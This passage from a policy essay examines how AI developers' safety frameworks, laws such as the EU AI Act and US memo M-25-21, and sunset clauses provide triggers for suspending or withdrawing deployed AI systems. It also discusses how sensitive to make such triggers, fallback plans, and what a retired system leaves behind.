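Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version no longer includes the promise to withdraw. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide what to do in response. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from competitors' models, the board and an outside trust must also approve their decision.

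Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models when it has a clear lead, or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This describes the competitive problem fairly, but the conditions make the promise depend on facts about rivals that Anthropic may not know and outsiders can't check.

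OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, comes closer to a trigger for withdrawing a model already in use. Before deployment, OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. But the framework's sections on safety measures and incident response do not link those conditions to withdrawing the model. They commit staff to investigating, containing and fixing the problem, but do not specify whether the model stays available meanwhile.

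Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first external release, monitors it afterwards, and reassesses later versions if they are substantially more capable. A model that reaches an "alert threshold" may be nearing a dangerous level of ability, so the company prepares a response, usually extra safeguards. If the company judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level, it may raise the threshold instead. This could be a sensible correction if the threshold was set too low, but the company makes that judgement itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique, objects to this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

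### Triggers that move

Companies can rewrite their own rules, and they are most likely to want to when a rule is about to work against their interests. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. In April and again in July, it changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research, and in May it changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

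thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments with the February rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the change, answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so. Version 2.2 supports the reply, since a footnote in it warned that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. But this also means the old promise to withdraw a model was weaker than it sounded.

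Some revisions are improvements. Much of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when nobody had seen models like today's, and one of Anthropic's changes gave its outside trust the power to demand an independent review of a risk report. A developer that could never correct a badly written threshold would end up ignoring it. A better arrangement might let a company tighten a threshold immediately but make it wait six months to loosen one, and keep the old threshold for any model already in use. The company could then fix its mistakes, but it couldn't loosen a threshold as soon as a model crossed it.

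### What the law can require

A developer's board can't change a statute. Several laws and official rules now cover AI systems in use, but not all of them address withdrawing a system.

| Rule | When it applies | What must or may follow | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | A provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act | The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit |
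| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act | The authority must require correction, withdrawal or recall | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission finds it necessary for a general-purpose model | The Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall | August 2026 |
| US memo M-25-21 | A federal agency's high-impact AI lacks the minimum safeguards | The agency must stop using it or obtain a waiver | April 2026 |
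| California, SB 53 | A large developer publishes a framework or has a serious incident | Disclosure and reports, but no withdrawal | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | January 2027 |

European authorities can use their powers before an accident happens. Under Article 79, a company has at most 15 working days to comply. If it doesn't, the authority can ban or restrict the system. Article 82 also lets authorities act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. For now, Article 79 is weaker than it looks, because most of the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Authorities also need evidence to use these powers, and the provider usually has most of it.

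M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025, comes closest to a rule that stops a system by default. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. After that, an agency must safely discontinue any covered system that lacks them. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if the officer judges that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must reassess each waiver every year.

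The memo's history shows that deadlines can slip. An earlier version, from 2024, required agencies to comply or stop by 1 December 2024. Agencies listed more than 200 uses of AI that affected rights or safety, and most received extensions of up to a year. The 2025 memo then replaced the earlier one and moved the deadline to April 2026, 16 months after the original date. Some of the delay was probably reasonable, since abruptly switching off a medical or security system can hurt people, but officials who expected the deadline to move would have been right. To judge the new rule, researchers should compare the number of systems that agencies stopped in April 2026 with the number they waived, and then check how many waivers survive their first annual review.

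California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lets the state seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let the state order a model off the market. A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

SB 53 may even discourage developers from promising to withdraw a system. A developer that makes this promise in its framework risks a fine for breaking it, while one that promises only to investigate can leave the system running without that risk. Legislators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every framework to include a withdrawal trigger, even if each developer chose its own.

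### Expiry dates

American states have used a simpler rule, the sunset clause, for half a century. It closes an agency or programme on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it, so delay, which usually protects an existing programme, ends it instead. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within a few years.

Texas has one of the longest records of sunset reviews. Since 1977 these reviews have led legislators to abolish around 40 agencies outright and merge or transfer roughly 50 more. About four in five reviews ended with the agency continuing, often with changes. Across the states, the bodies that closed tended to be small. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and money.

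These figures do not show how many closures the sunset laws caused. Lewis's federal data show that agencies also end without such laws, and most of the agencies that survived review may have deserved to. The clearest benefit of sunset laws is that a review takes place without anybody having to start an argument. An AI system could have a similar review date, when its deployer must show recent test results and a working fallback or lose permission to run it.

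Expiry dates can also take effect by accident. In 2019 Texas legislators failed to agree on the future of the State Board of Plumbing Examiners before their session ended, so the board was due to close even though few people wanted the state to stop licensing plumbers. Governor Greg Abbott kept it open until 2021 with an executive order, citing the need for plumbers after Hurricane Harvey. He may well have been right, but the episode shows how easily a determined official can override an expiry date when the service seems essential. Officials would probably also keep an AI system running past its expiry date if a ministry couldn't do without it.

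### How sensitive to make the trigger

A trigger can fail by stopping good systems as well as by missing bad ones. Suppose that about ten of the 500 refused claims the insurer checks each month, or 2%, are normally found to be wrongful refusals, and that a serious fault would double the rate. Chance alone makes the count vary from month to month, so the insurer has to choose between frequent false alarms and slow detection.

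| Suspend the model at | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching the fault in its first month | Chance of catching it within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 wrongful refusals | 64% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 18 wrongful refusals | 15% | 71% | Over 97% |
| 22 wrongful refusals | Under 1% | 35% | 73% |

The best trigger depends on what a pause costs. The most sensitive one produces about one false alarm a year on average. If trained handlers are waiting and a false alarm costs €0.1 million, that trigger costs about €0.1 million a year. If the insurer has no handlers and each pause costs €3 million, it costs about €2.9 million a year, nearly twice what the model saves. The insurer would have to raise the threshold to 22 and accept that it might miss a serious fault for months.

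False alarms cause other problems too. A hospital that suspends a good scan reader may miss tumours, and staff who have seen several needless suspensions will trust the next alarm less. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdown. The insurer could respond to 15 wrongful refusals by checking another 2,000 claims, and suspend the model only if the larger sample confirmed the problem. This would remove most false alarms but delay any suspension by a few days.

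### Making it cheaper to stop

Google's engineers sometimes deliberately shut down Chubby, a service that helps programs on thousands of machines coordinate, to keep other teams from depending on it too heavily. Marc Alvidrez describes the practice in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff. The global version of Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built software on the assumption that it never would. When it did fail, some of Google's public products failed with it. The engineers then set a reliability target for Chubby, and they take it down if it has done better than the target in a given quarter. Teams that depend on it too heavily find out soon after they create the dependency, while it is still easy to remove.

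A service with a 99.9% target can be down for about 130 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If the insurer switched off its claims model for two hours each quarter, it would soon hear from the fraud analyst who had been copying the risk scores. It would learn less about how well its staff work without the model, because claims can wait two hours. To test that, the insurer would need to have handlers work without the model for a week and measure their speed and accuracy.

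Some deployers must already plan for losing a supplier. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have and test exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. If the insurer buys its claims model from a developer and claims handling counts as such a function, it should already have a tested plan for leaving that developer.

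The easiest exit plan is a contract with a second AI supplier, as the Pentagon learned from its reliance on Claude. The insurer could send a tenth of its claims to the second model all the time, to keep that model's prompts and tests in working order. It would still be exposed to any fault that both models share. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that both models have one is 0.04%. If half of each model's faults come from a shared weakness, the chance is about 1%, or 25 times as high.

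Shared weaknesses are likely when developers use similar methods and data. A deployer that wants to be able to withdraw AI altogether therefore has to pay for a fallback that looks wasteful in an ordinary year, such as a reserve of trained people who regularly do some of the work by hand. This may not be worth the money for low-stakes work, but it makes more sense when a long interruption would be dangerous.

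### What a retired system leaves behind

Withdrawal can be incomplete even after the software is off. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) sorts what remains into six kinds and gives an auditor a question to ask about each. The examples here apply them to the insurer.

| What remains | Question for an auditor | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Do outsiders still doubt the organisation? | Customers assume that a machine refused their claim |
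| Unowned responsibility | Who is in charge of putting things right? | The insurer and the developer blame each other |
| Lost skill | Could staff do the old work competently today? | New handlers have never judged a claim alone |
| Bad data | Do records still contain the system's judgements? | Old risk scores stay in customers' files |
| Old procedures | Does the workflow still assume the system's output? | A form still asks for a risk score |
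| Unrepaired harm | Are particular people still worse off? | Wrongly refused customers remain unpaid |

Bad data may be the easiest problem to miss. If the insurer trains a new model on files that contain the old model's scores, the new model can have the same fault.

Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for managing these remains, starting with a written trigger and threshold for withdrawal. The organisation then preserves the system's decisions and logs, reviews incidents and near misses, and checks its data, procedures and skills. It also gives people a way to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, and records the lessons for the next purchase.

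Frimpong doubts that many organisations would adopt the protocol voluntarily, because they would be producing evidence for lawsuits against themselves while less candid competitors avoided that burden. Large customers or regulators would have to require it, and some legal protection for honest reporting would help, as it does in aviation. No one has tried the protocol in practice, and the evidence for some kinds of debris is thin. One of Frimpong's two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it penalised women's applications. Frimpong acknowledges that no public account shows how the tool affected Amazon's recruiters afterwards.

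If a regulator imposes 13 steps only on organisations that withdraw a system, it makes withdrawal harder and gives them a reason to leave a risky system running, or to stop using it without formally retiring it. If the regulator instead required the logs, the list of users and the named officer from the first day of use, withdrawal would add little paperwork, and the same records would help to detect faults earlier.

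### How to tell whether a trigger holds

A drill can test both the suspension procedure and the risk officer's willingness to use it. The insurer's auditors could secretly add 20 false refusals to one month's sample, tell only the chair of the board, and see whether the officer, believing the result was real, orders the suspension that day. The chair would cancel the order before it affected customers. The drill would not show whether the officer could keep the model suspended for weeks despite angry customers and a chief executive who wanted it back.

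A regulator that oversees many deployers could test whether rules set in advance help by having a randomly chosen half set a trigger, a decision maker and a fallback, while the others keep their usual reviews. After two years, it would compare how often each group restricted a system within 30 days of a bad test result, and how many of those restrictions later proved unnecessary. Both groups would have to report their test results, because otherwise the regulator wouldn't learn about the warnings that deployers ignored.

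Too few developers make leading AI models for such a trial, so the evidence would have to come from a public record. Each developer would register its triggers before release, then report every time a model crossed a threshold, what the developer did, how long that took, and every later change to the threshold. If a developer raised a threshold after a model had crossed it and did not restrict the model, the trigger would count as having failed, unless an independent reviewer agreed that the old threshold was wrong.

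Even a good record would take time to become convincing. If developers honoured their triggers the first ten times, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation that applies to years without an accident. The ten cases would also have to include some profitable models with no ready successor, because developers would be most tempted to keep those. A trigger may also never fire because the developer set it too high, so outside testers would need to look for dangerous models that crossed no threshold.
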